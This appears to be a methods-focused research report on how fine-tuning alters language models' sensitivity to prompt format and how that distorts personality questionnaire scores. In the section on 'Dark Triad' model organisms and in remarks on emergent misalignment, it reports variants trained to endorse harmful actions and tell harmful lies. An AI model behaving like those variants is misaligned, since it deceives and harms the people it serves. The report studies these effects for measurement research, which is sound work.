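Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that a loss focused on replies encourages a model to memorize reply patterns at the expense of understanding the prompt. In line with this, ordinary tuning lowered the probability that the models gave to the prompts, while the probability of the replies mostly stayed about the same. But lowering the weight on the reply also reduces how much the model learns from replies, so some of the reduction in sensitivity may come from weaker training. The test prompts were also variations on prompts from one of the three training datasets.

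Choi's smaller models became steadier but Chatterjee and colleagues' models often did not, perhaps because the studies differed in design. Choi started from instruction-tuned models, trained them on one narrow task and tested them on that task. Chatterjee and colleagues started from base models, trained them to follow many kinds of instructions, and used a different measure. Variants in personality research usually fit neither case. A variant may be trained on insecure code or social media posts, for example, and then given a questionnaire. Because it isn't trained on the questionnaire, the steadiness that Choi's smaller models gained on their own task may not carry over.

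### Preferences for one option

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's preference for a particular answer letter. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on up to 1,514 four-option practice questions for the US bar exam. They measured option bias for each letter as the share of questions where the model chose it minus the share where it was correct.

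Before training, Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 chose C and D too often. Llama 2's overuse of C had nearly disappeared after about 75 to 125 training questions per area of law, and Llama 3's overuse of D also shrank. Accuracy rose at the same time, from 18.5% to 36.8% for Llama 2 and from 35.8% to 52.5% for Llama 3 in the best training conditions. Option bias, like A-bias, falls when the content margin grows, so the drop doesn't show whether the preference for the letter itself changed.

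The models also learned to reply in the required form. Llama 2 gave malformed replies 42.7% of the time before training and 5.3% after only ten training questions per area. For Llama 3, the share dropped from 30.5% to 1.6%. A variant that has learned to reply with a letter also gives more valid answers on a questionnaire than one that has not.

The study tried several prompt formats, including numbered lists, Markdown and JSON (a structured data format). The standard deviation of Llama 3's accuracy across configurations fell from 20.6 percentage points to 4.9 after training on 20 questions per area. Fernandes and colleagues appear to have trained a separate version for each configuration and tested it in the same one. If so, the smaller spread means that training worked about equally well in every format. It doesn't show whether a version trained on JSON would be less sensitive to a change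 of format, or whether its old preference for D would return if it were given a numbered list.

### Training in one format or in many

Changing the format after fine-tuning is likely to cause problems because each training step makes the desired reply more probable given the whole prompt, including its format. If every training prompt has the same instruction and layout, nothing in the data separates the desired behaviour from that wording and punctuation, so the new behaviour can depend partly on the format.

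Choi's results show signs of this. In the shopping task, each variant scored highest on the instruction it was trained with, under both readouts. On that instruction, it was 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the variant trained with the other instruction.

This advantage can raise the measured sensitivity because it pulls one score away from the rest. When computed from the published averages without the first variant's training instruction, the sensitivity of that variant's written answers falls from about 0.012 to 0.008 instead of rising. For the second variant, sensitivity still rises, from 0.012 to 0.015.

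In the passage-ranking task, none of the ten test instructions had appeared in training. The 8B variant trained with the detailed instruction improved on eight of them and got worse on two. One of the two was a bare question, "Does the passage answer the query?", which is very different from the long definition in its training prompts. The brief and detailed instructions differ in both length and strictness, so Choi does not attribute the effect to either.

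Training on several formats should make the format a less useful cue. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, tested this with 11,842 knowledge questions. They rewrote each one as a multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended question, with three paraphrases of each. A model solved a question in one format if it answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. The researchers defined robustness as

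robustness = share of questions solved in all four formats / share solved in at least one

The table shows the results for GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The second and third rows used equal numbers of training examples.

| Fine-tuning | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
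| All four formats for a random 30% of questions, multiple choice for the rest | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| All four formats for every question | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |

Extra multiple-choice training raised the model's multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2%, but it did not increase the number of questions the model solved in all four formats. Liu and colleagues describe this as a slight loss of robustness. Measured robustness fell only because its denominator, the number of questions solved in at least one format, grew. It is safer to conclude that training in one format brought no benefit in the others. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

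Mixed formats did help, and using them for 30% of the questions produced much of the gain. The measure has a weakness, because a model can guess true/false answers correctly half the time, which inflates the share of questions solved in at least one format. The rise in the share solved in all four is less affected. A larger model, GLM4-32B, started with a robustness of 28.9%, higher than the 9B model reached after full training, and still improved to 33.3%.

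Liu and colleagues tested new questions, but only in the four formats used in training. A harder test would use new tasks and new wordings. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on up to 48 datasets, with several phrasings of each prompt, and tested them on 11 datasets of other kinds. Mixing the phrasings improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce how much the score on a single example varied between phrasings.

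Sadrieh looked for the cause in the training steps. Training on one phrasing of an example would move each weight in the model slightly up or down. For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings would have moved the weight in opposite directions, and averaging the changes shrank them by about a fifth. If four phrasings each moved weights up or down at random, at least two would disagree on 87.5% of the weights. The phrasings mostly pulled the model in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.54, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

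Two new methods in the thesis drop the smaller or randomly chosen weight changes, then average only those that agree with the dominant direction for each weight. They nearly halved the variation per example in the fully fine-tuned 0.6B and 1B models. Sadrieh trained only small adapters for the two 8B models and does not claim the same benefit there. Training on varied prompts can therefore reduce format sensitivity, but variety alone doesn't guarantee a reduction.

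The thesis also shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a model answers one question correctly only in format 1 and another only in format 2. Its accuracy is 50% in both formats, so a comparison of averages finds no sensitivity, yet both answers changed. Sadrieh compared the gap between the best and worst phrasing of a whole dataset with the average gap for a single example:

interaction share = 1 − gap for the dataset / average gap per example

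In the invented case, the first gap is 0 and the second is 1, so the share is 100%. Across Sadrieh's models and test datasets, the share averaged 54%. Choi's standard deviation of overall performance can miss this part of the sensitivity because it compares averages over all queries. On a questionnaire, shifts that differ from item to item would partly cancel in a trait score, but a shift common to many items would remain.

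### Chat templates

Fine-tuning is more likely to hold the chat template constant than any other part of the format, because training software usually adds the same markers to every example. Choi used each model's own template throughout, so the results don't show how sensitivity to instructions changes when the template is unfamiliar.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version often means giving one of them a prompt format unlike its training data. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* gave both versions plain prompts without a chat template. This kept the input identical, but instruction-tuned models are normally trained on conversations inside a template, so the plain prompts were probably closer to the base models' training data. Adding the template would reverse the problem, since a base model may never have learned what the template's markers mean.

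The same mismatch can arise between variants. If one variant is fine-tuned on computer code inside a chat template and another on plain social media posts, a questionnaire prompt will resemble one training set more than the other. If the behaviour each variant learned depends partly on that resemblance, the questionnaire will bring out more of it in one variant than in the other. The resulting gap in scores would look like a difference in traits, although another template might reduce or reverse it. This could affect research on emergent misalignment, where some variants are trained on insecure code and then answer questions in ordinary language.

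Fine-tuning can therefore raise or lower format sensitivity, depending on the training data, the size of the model and the formats used in training. Measuring sensitivity in the base model or one of its variants does not show how sensitive the others are, so researchers have to present the same items in several formats to every variant they want to compare.

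## How one format effect can move many trait scores at once

When fine-tuning changes how a model reacts to a questionnaire's format, it can shift several trait scores at once in two ways. Fine-tuning may make variants differ in response bias, which affects scores on every scale with unequal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Or it may make a variant's answers depend less on the items' content, which pulls high and low scores toward the middle. We derived both explanations from the scoring formulas above; they are not published findings.

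### Differences in response bias

The earlier scoring formula gives response bias a keying weight of w = 1 − 2p, where p is the share of reverse-keyed items. A variant has many traits, but in this model it has only one bias:

score 1 = trait 1 + w₁ × bias

score 2 = trait 2 + w₂ × bias

If the bias is unrelated to the traits, the covariance of the two scores across variants is

covariance of the scores = covariance of the traits + w₁ × w₂ × variance of the bias

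Suppose that two traits are unrelated and each has a variance of 0.10, while the bias has a variance of 0.15. The first scale has only forward-keyed items (w₁ = 1) and the second has 20% reverse-keyed items (w₂ = 0.6). The covariance of the scores is then 1 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Their variances are 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and 0.10 + 0.6² × 0.15 = 0.154, which gives a correlation of

0.09 / √(0.25 × 0.154) ≈ 0.46

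Random noise would weaken this correlation, but a researcher could still see a clear link between two unrelated traits. The next table uses different keying for the second scale and adds a case where the traits really correlate at −0.5.

| Reverse-keyed items in the second scale | w₂ | Score correlation, unrelated traits | Score correlation, traits at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
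| 20% | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 60% | −0.2 | −0.18 | −0.49 |

If neither scale has reverse-keyed items, the bias turns a fairly strong negative correlation into a positive one. If the second scale has more reverse-keyed than forward-keyed items, the same bias creates a negative correlation between unrelated traits.

The bias described so far could be a stable habit of agreeing, but it could also be a preference for the number 5. In that case, reversing the numbering flips the sign of the bias in every variant. The two scores still correlate at 0.46 within each format, because both errors change sign together, but the first trait's score in one format and the second trait's score in the other correlate at −0.46. A habit of agreeing would make that correlation +0.46. Finding the same correlation within a second format therefore doesn't show that it comes from the traits.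 Researchers also need the correlations between formats.

### Loss of content weight

The content weight, c, is the share of a model's answering that depends on what the items say rather than on their format. If the rest of the answering averages out to the midpoint, then on a scale from 1 to 5

score = 3 + c × (true score − 3)

The true score is the score the variant would get if its answers depended only on content. In the table, the content weight falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the true scores stay the same.

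| | True score | Score at c = 0.9 | Score at c = 0.5 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.5 | 4.35 | 3.75 | −0.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.3 | 4.17 | 3.65 | −0.52 |
| Neuroticism | 1.6 | 1.74 | 2.30 | +0.56 |

Agreeableness and conscientiousness seem to fall, and neuroticism seems to rise. The example at the start of this report has the same pattern. All three scores began 1.5 points from the midpoint and ended 0.8 points from it, as they would if the content weight had fallen by almost half.

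Content weight can also create correlations across variants. If it varies independently of the traits,

covariance of the scores = average of c² × covariance of the traits + variance of c × d₁ × d₂

where d is the average distance of a true score from the midpoint, positive above it and negative below. Take the three true scores in the table as averages, and let the traits be unrelated with a variance of 0.10 each. If c has an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.15, agreeableness correlates at 0.46 with conscientiousness and at −0.48 with neuroticism.

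Those signs match the usual pattern in people, whose agreeableness and conscientiousness tend to correlate positively with each other and negatively with neuroticism. But a set of variants could produce this pattern because they have similar, favourable profiles and their answers depend on the items' content to different degrees. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that a questionnaire measures human-like traits in them.

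The part of the answering that ignores content need not average out to the midpoint. If it produces an average answer of m, the formula becomes

score = c × true score + (1 − c) × [3 + w × (m − 3)]

With m = 3, or with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, this formula reduces to the simpler one. With m = 5, a variant that loses content weight also gains a bias toward high numbers, so both mechanisms affect its scores.

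### How to tell the explanations apart

| | Real change in traits | Change in response bias | Loss of content weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the scores | Any | The same for all scales with mostly forward-keyed items | Toward the midpoint |
| Size of the change | Any | Proportional to the keying weight | Proportional to the distance from the midpoint |
| Can a score cross the midpoint? | Yes | Yes | No, unless a bias comes with it |
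| Raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items | Move in opposite directions | Move in the same direction | Move toward the midpoint |
| Effect of reversing the numbering | None | Reverses the change if the bias is a preference for certain numbers | Scores stay near the midpoint |

These patterns are more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving them, because real changes in several traits could look like either format effect. A variant could also choose the middle answer in every format, which would compress its scores without making it sensitive to format. To show that a format effect is responsible, researchers would have to find that variants with compressed scores also change their answers more when the format changes.

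### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning may raise content weight. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, the six tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than their base models on openness, 0.5 higher on agreeableness and 1 lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ reliably. If the base models answered mostly near the middle and tuning made them follow the items more closely, scores on favourable traits would rise and neuroticism would fall, which matches the results for three of the five traits.

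The links between questionnaires also fit this explanation. Han and colleagues predicted scores on the self-regulation questionnaire from all five traits together. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness had a reliable effect. In the tuned models, all five traits did, and the effect was negative only for neuroticism. The habit of choosing flattering answers, discussed earlier, would produce the same signs. A preference for high numbers would fit less well, because on scales with mostly forward-keyed items it would raise neuroticism scores along with the others.

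Han and colleagues also varied the prompt. Every model answered each item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The scores of tuned models varied less for every trait except agreeableness. Because this comparison combines system prompts, temperatures and repeats, the drop may reflect less random noise, less sensitivity to the prompt, or both. If format sensitivity drives the trait scores, the models whose sensitivity fell most should show the largest shifts in those scores. Six pairs of models are too few to test that reliably.

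A prompt's meaning can also move several scores at once. When Han and colleagues told the tuned models to play a person with strong self-regulation, self-regulation and conscientiousness rose, but agreeableness and openness fell. A loss of content weight would not explain this, because it would lower all the high scores together. These results come from a regression that includes all six scores, so each is the change in one trait with the others held constant. The persona had no significant effect on risk-taking in a card game, so even a change that depends on content may be confined to self-description.

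### One component across 45 questionnaires

The largest shared pattern so far comes from separate models rather than fine-tuned variants. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, well-being and other subjects. They computed one score per questionnaire and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance. The first component captured 47.1% of the variance and the second only 12.0%. Thirty-two of the 45 scores had an absolute correlation above 0.50 with the first component.

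Either format mechanism could produce a component of this size. If k scores all correlate at r, the first component has a share of

[1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

With 45 scores and r = 0.46, as in the worked example for response bias, the share is 47%. The match is a coincidence of the example's numbers. A real trait shared by all the questionnaires could also produce this figure. To find the cause, researchers have to look at which items and which models score high.

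Plisiecki and colleagues attribute the component partly to differences in how readily models endorse statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other subjective states, and partly to social desirability.

A statistical analysis of the items' wording linked the component to words for bodily symptoms and distress, but it explained only 6.9% of the differences between items. When the models were asked to answer as a typical human would, without claiming the experience as their own, the variance between models fell by about 61%, with especially large drops on some items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gives more weight to items with larger drops correlated at 0.86 with the component. That correlation overstates the support, because both measures use the same answers from the neutral condition.

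The third kind of evidence comes from three psychology students, who rated 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (a standardized effect of 0.23), and items that make a respondent look good tended to correlate negatively (−0.41). Together, the six properties the students rated, including these two, explained 22.1% of the variation between items in their correlation with the component. This figure describes differences between items, not between models, so it isn't the share of the component itself that inner experience and social desirability account for.

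The study cannot isolate a format factor, because every model received the same prompt template within a condition. The three conditions differed in who was supposed to answer: an unspecified respondent, a typical human, or the model itself using "functional analogs" of human experience. They also differed in length and instructions, so meaning and format changed together. In the third condition, the first component captured 41.3% of the variance. The models' ranking on the score based on the drops in variance had a correlation of 0.48 with their ranking under the neutral prompt. A model's rank therefore depends a good deal on the prompt, though not necessarily because of its format.

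Response bias could have affected these scores even where a questionnaire has balanced keying. Instead of using the published scoring keys, Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each item by how closely its answers varied with a shared pattern in that questionnaire. A preference for high numbers therefore might not cancel out, as with the 25-model questionnaire discussed earlier.

The item correlations nevertheless count against a simple preference for high numbers. Seven of the ten strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, which has items such as "How I dress is important to me." In its published form, 1 means "very true" and 4 means "very false". If the study kept that order, models high on the component tended to agree with these items by choosing low numbers, so the component would follow agreement rather than the size of the number.

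The content of the items must play some part, as Plisiecki and colleagues claim. Models that scored high on the component tended to reject an item about usually staying calm when things go badly (a correlation of −0.65), so a general habit of agreeing does not explain everything either.

Differences in content weight could explain both associations in the students' ratings. Suppose models that follow the items closely deny having bodily sensations or faults and accept flattering statements. A model with a lower content weight would answer all these items nearer the middle. It would seem to claim more inner experience and more faults, and to describe itself less favourably, than the other models.

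Some models' scores on the component would fit this explanation. Command R7B, a small model, scored highest and GPT-5.4 Pro scored lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5. But developers may also have trained some models more thoroughly to deny having feelings, which would produce a similar order. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that post-training created the component, and they propose testing open models at successive stages of training.

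The Gavagai scale, one of the 45 questionnaires, can help detect habits of answering because it asks about a meaningless word, so no real trait should connect its eight items. Its first factor accounted for 27.9% of the variance on the paper's measure, compared with 19.0% for the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale. Both analyses used two factors, which can overlap, so these percentages are not exact shares. A habit of answering is the more obvious explanation for the Gavagai result, though models may also differ consistently in what they take the word to mean. A strong correlation between the Gavagai score and the main component would suggest that the habit extends to the other questionnaires.

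### A keying pattern in repeated runs

A factor that groups items by their keying is more direct evidence of response bias. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers to the HEXACO-60, a six-trait personality questionnaire, from 365 people and about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The items grouped largely by trait in people, but in both models the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, most of which have nothing in common except their keying.

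GPT-3.5 Turbo's trait scores were also implausible. Its scores on four dark traits each had a correlation of 0.40 or 0.41 with honesty-humility, whereas in people the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. Four nearly identical values suggest that the dark scores rose and fell together from run to run. For GPT-4, the same correlations were negative, between −0.22 and −0.24. A researcher who looked only at trait scores might have accepted the questionnaires for GPT-4, even though the items did not group by trait for that model either.

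These are correlations between runs of one model, and other features of the design could have contributed to them. Each run had a randomly chosen temperature, and one prompt contained all the items, so an early answer could influence later ones. Peereboom and colleagues repeated the factor analysis at ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure, so temperature is unlikely to have caused the grouping. Their prompt also used unusual answer codes, H1 to H5 for one questionnaire and D1 to D6 for the other, and they did not test a second set of codes.

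### Fine-tuning on dark traits

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* is a better test of what training does to many traits because it describes 56 fine-tuned variants. The researchers fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, to strongly agree or strongly disagree with statements from questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

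Four "dark" datasets contained the replies that give the highest trait score. Three covered one trait each, and the fourth combined all three traits. Four "light" datasets contained the opposite replies to the same statements. The researchers reworded some statements so that half of the replies in each dataset expressed agreement. For example, the Machiavellianism data had 18 statements with "strongly agree" and 18 with "strongly disagree".

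The variants then answered the Short Dark Triad, which has nine items per trait. None of these items were in the training data. The untuned models averaged 2.73 on Machiavellianism, 2.65 on narcissism and 2.16 on psychopathy. The table gives the average change for the dark variants.

| Training data | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
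| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| All three | +1.26 | +1.11 | +1.41 |

A loss of content weight alone cannot explain these changes. That loss could have raised the psychopathy score only to the midpoint of 3, but training on Machiavellianism raised it to 3.86. The other two scores also started below the midpoint and rose above it in every row.

The rows are very similar. Training on psychopathy produced almost the same profile as training on Machiavellianism, but was about 83% as strong. Narcissism scores rose more, relative to the other traits, when the training data included narcissism items. Most of the change in these averages therefore follows one shared pattern, and a smaller part is specific to narcissism.

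Psychologists describe a "dark core" that the three traits share in people, a readiness to pursue one's own benefit at others' expense. Training could have strengthened something similar in the models, or it could have created a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items. In the published Short Dark Triad, all nine Machiavellianism items are forward-keyed, while three narcissism items and two psychopathy items are reverse-keyed. A bias toward agreeing would therefore raise narcissism by 0.33 times as much as Machiavellianism, and psychopathy by 0.56 times as much. If it raised Machiavellianism by 1.49, it would raise narcissism by 0.50 and psychopathy by 0.83. The measured increases in those two traits were about twice as large.

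A habit of agreeing combined with a loss of content weight comes closer to the measured scores. Suppose that the Machiavellian variants answered 5 to a fixed share of the items, regardless of content, and answered the rest like the untuned models. To raise Machiavellianism from 2.73 to 4.22, that share must be 66%, so c = 0.34 and m = 5 in the general formula. The table compares the resulting predictions with the measured scores. It includes affective dissonance, an empathy scale on which enjoying other people's suffering lowers the score. The prediction for this scale assumes that all its items are reverse-keyed.

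| | Untuned models | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 4.22 (used to set the share) | 4.22 |
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.32 | 3.60 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.44 | 3.86 |
| Affective dissonance | 4.64 | 2.25 | 2.39 |

The predictions for the other three scales use only one adjustable number and are within 0.42 points of the measured scores. These averages alone do not rule out a strong tendency to agree.

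The training data make it unlikely that such a habit is the whole explanation. Half of the replies expressed disagreement, so the models were not trained to agree in general. The light datasets differed from the dark ones only in which statements received which reply, but the light variants' scores fell, averaging 1.89 over the three traits compared with 2.51 for the untuned models. (The paper gives 2.73 as the overall baseline, but that is its figure for Machiavellianism alone.) The direction of the change must therefore depend on content.

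The balance is less certain for the psychopathy dataset, because the researchers had to remove 20 of its 64 statements when they trained the GPT models. Those statements violated OpenAI's usage policies. The removal does not affect the variants trained only on Machiavellianism, which had the largest increases in Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

It is unclear how much of the increase reflects a change in traits. Most items in the Short Dark Triad describe dark traits, so a variant scores high whether it agrees with dark statements in particular or with nearly everything. Separate scores for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would help distinguish these two cases. A variant that has become more psychopathic should reject a reverse-keyed statement about avoiding dangerous situations, but one that tends to agree with any statement should accept it.

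The moral dilemmas in the study have a similar weakness, because endorsing the harmful action is always the dark answer. Machiavellian variants endorsed harm more often both in dilemmas where it is wrong on any view (54.0%, up from 22.3%) and in those where it serves a greater good (71.2%, up from 49.6%). If the variants endorsed the action in 41% of dilemmas regardless of content and answered the rest as before, that would explain the first increase and raise the second rate to 70.2%, close to the observed 71.2%.

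In a deception task, the same variants told more harmful lies and were honest slightly less often when honesty helped someone else. If "yes" meant taking the described action, a habit of saying yes would have increased both lies and honesty, so this result suggests that the change depends on content.

The changes carried over to a new form of answer, since the variants had learned in training to reply with a sentence and the test required a number from 1 to 5. But the study reports questionnaire results for only this form, so it does not measure how sensitive each variant was to format.

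Format sensitivity may have changed, since the researchers say that the variants overfitted to the short replies in their training data and became worse at following instructions. Psychopathy scores in the Machiavellian group had a standard deviation of 1.11, so training probably changed some variants far more than others. Those differences could come from the traits, from how well each base model learned the data, or from how each variant reacted to the numbered scale.

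### The untested link

No published study appears to have measured both format sensitivity and many traits on the same set of fine-tuned variants. The claim that changes in format sensitivity make trait scores move together is therefore an inference from separate results. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias dominates the differences between released models, and Choi found that variants of one model can react differently to the same instruction. The formulas above show how such differences would affect trait scores, but not how large the differences are in a real set of variants.

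Costa and Vicente provide some of the missing data by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Training on insecure code increased the variation between personas by 88%, while training on secure code increased it by only 1%. The stability of repeated answers fell by 77% with insecure code and by 57% with secure code.

After training on insecure code, the model's answers differed more between personas, and the share of answers at the ends of the scale doubled. A simple loss of influence from the prompt's content should have made the answers differ less between personas and move toward the middle. Scores on many traits could still move together in this variant, with high scores rising and low ones falling.

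Costa and Vicente's two measures cannot show whether the model also became biased toward one end of the scale, because reversing an item's scale doesn't change either measure.

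## What averaging over randomized formats removes and what it leaves

If a variant's scores depend on the format, researchers can ask the same items in many formats and average the answers. Survey researchers were shuffling answer options to cancel out order effects before language models existed, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues borrowed that method for their census experiment. Randomized-format averaging extends it to every part of the prompt that can change without changing the question. Averaging weakens reactions that differ between formats, but it doesn't remove a response tendency that is the same in all of them.

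### The procedure

1. List the parts of the prompt that can change (instruction, item wording, option labels, answer order, separators, chat template) and write several versions of each.
2. Draw one version of each part at random.
3. Ask the variant the item in that format, in a fresh conversation.
4. Convert the answer back to the questionnaire's own scale. If A means "very accurate" and E means "very inaccurate", a reply of B becomes 4.
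5. Repeat with new draws and average the converted answers to each item.
6. Reverse-score the items and combine them into trait scores as usual.

Every variant should answer in the same randomly drawn formats. If one variant gets mostly letters and another mostly numerals, the average effect of those labels will look like a difference between the variants.

The software package that Kreutner and colleagues describe can shuffle or reverse the answers, replace the labels and paraphrase the questions. It can also remove a "don't know" option or a neutral midpoint, but this changes which answers a respondent can give, so those versions don't belong in a list of equivalent formats.

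Random draws balance the formats only in the long run. If half of all formats reverse the answer order, ten draws contain exactly five reversed ones only about a quarter of the time. Using every drawn format twice, once in each order, avoids this imbalance. More thorough designs need more prompts. According to *GYROval* (2026), rotating k options through every position takes k times as many prompts as asking once, and using every possible order takes k! times as many, which is 5 or 120 prompts per item for a five-point scale.

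### What happens to the covariance

Let b be a variant's response bias averaged over all the formats in the pool, and let g be the extra bias it shows in one particular format. Differences between variants in g are the variant-by-format interaction. With the keying weight w from the earlier formulas,

score = trait + w × (b + g)

If a researcher runs the whole questionnaire in F formats and averages the results, the covariance of two trait scores contains a spurious part:

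spurious covariance = w₁ × w₂ × (variance of b + variance of g / F)

Suppose b has a variance of 0.05, g has a variance of 0.20, and both keying weights are 1. The spurious covariance is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 with one format and 0.05 + 0.20/10 = 0.07 when averaged over ten. The table also includes two unrelated traits with a variance of 0.10 each and assumes no random noise.

| How the researcher draws formats | Spurious covariance | Variance of each score | Correlation of the scores |
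|---|---|---|---|
| One format for the whole questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Ten formats, each for the whole questionnaire | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| One format per trait, drawn separately | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| A new format for each item, ten items per trait | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Drawing separate formats for each trait or item keeps scores from sharing the same format effects. A variant's reaction to letter labels may still distort its agreeableness score, but it no longer distorts conscientiousness in the same direction, so the interaction acts as noise. The last row needs no more prompts than the first, and its spurious covariance is slightly lower than with ten full runs, which need ten times as many prompts.

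The correlation in the third row is as low as 0.14 partly because noise makes up most of each score's variance. The same noise would also shrink a real correlation between the traits. If the traits correlated at 0.5, their own covariance of 0.05 would add only 0.14 to the correlation in that row, compared with 0.29 in the last row.

These results assume that the bias is unrelated to the traits, that a format pushes all forward-keyed items by the same amount, that the researcher draws the formats independently, and that the variants give valid answers in every format. The value of b also depends on the pool of formats. If no format in the pool reverses the answer order, a preference for the top of the list counts as stable bias, and averaging over more formats from that pool will not reduce it.

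*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) uses language models to simulate survey respondents. It randomly assigns each one an instruction and a style of persona description, from three options each, and keeps both for all 100 questions. Sample averages therefore cover all the versions, but any reaction to an instruction affects all of a respondent's answers. Correlations between questions can still contain a method factor, which here includes the instruction's average effect because different respondents get different instructions.

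Adding items does not remove error caused by the format. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows this for probes, which read a property from a model's internal activations instead of asking the model about it. The interaction between model and wrapper (the prompt text around each item) had 13.4 times the variance of the interaction between model and item. The reliability of the comparison between models would reach only 0.021 with unlimited items, but 0.541 with unlimited wrappers. Four models that seemed to differ by 0.102 on the published measure differed by only 0.023 after averaging over wrappers.

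Dividing an interaction by the number of conditions is a standard step in generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores among its sources. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies it to prompt templates and answer formats. Its reliability coefficient is

reliability = variance of persons / (variance of persons + variance of error)

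where the error includes every interaction that involves the person, divided by the number of conditions averaged. With variants in place of persons, the numbers above give 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43 for one format and 0.15 / 0.17 = 0.88 for ten. But the 0.15 consists of 0.10 from the trait and 0.05 from stable bias. The coefficient treats both as real differences between variants, so high reliability across formats doesn't show that the score measures the trait.

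### A bias toward an answer's meaning

A variant that tends to agree will do so whether "agree" is labeled A, E or 5, and wherever it appears in the list. After conversion, its answers are too high in every format, so their average is too high as well. Paraphrasing the items doesn't help as long as agreement still means the same thing.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), for example, asked 16 models whether a proposed action was wise and measured how cautious their answers were. Under each of five rewordings in which "yes" still meant approval, at least 15 of the models appeared cautious. An average over those rewordings would have shown the same caution. The study then asked whether the action was unwise or a mistake, so a cautious model should say "yes". Seven models remained cautious under all three reversed wordings. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B did not, so their original caution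 was at least partly a preference for the word "no".

On a questionnaire, removing such a preference requires reverse-keyed items. Averaging over formats and balancing the keying remove different biases, so neither can replace the other.

### The pull toward the midpoint

Averaging can leave an error even when the bias is a preference for a label, which it should remove. In the earlier two-option model, content favoured "disagree" by 0.4, so an unbiased model would choose "agree" with probability 0.40. The next table shows the average over both label assignments for different bonuses to label A.

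| Bonus for label A | "Agree" labelled A | "Agree" labelled B | Average | Gap between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With a bonus of 3, the average is 0.48. Averaging cancels the large errors in the individual formats but leaves the score biased toward the midpoint, because content has little influence in either format when the label preference is strong.

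If variants differ in how strongly they prefer a label, averaging over label orders removes the direction of the preference but leaves differences in content weight. Earlier, such differences alone produced a correlation of −0.48 between agreeableness and neuroticism, although the traits themselves were unrelated, and averaging would not remove that correlation.

The pull comes from averaging probabilities. Averaging the score differences instead, as in the earlier calculation of the content margin, avoids it in this example. With a bonus of 3, the differences are 2.6 and −3.4, and their average of −0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.40. Multiplying each option's probabilities in the two orders and rescaling ranks the options the same way, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

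Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested this kind of product on multiple-choice benchmarks with 41 open models. Reversing a list of four options pairs A with D and B with C. If a model's preference falls steadily from A to D, the two letters in each pair balance and the preference cancels. If the model prefers the outer letters to the inner ones, both letters in a pair carry the same preference, so it remains. On average, about half of a model's letter preference was of this second kind. Reversal has the same weakness on a five-point scale, because the middle label stays in the middle and a preference for "C" or "3" remains.

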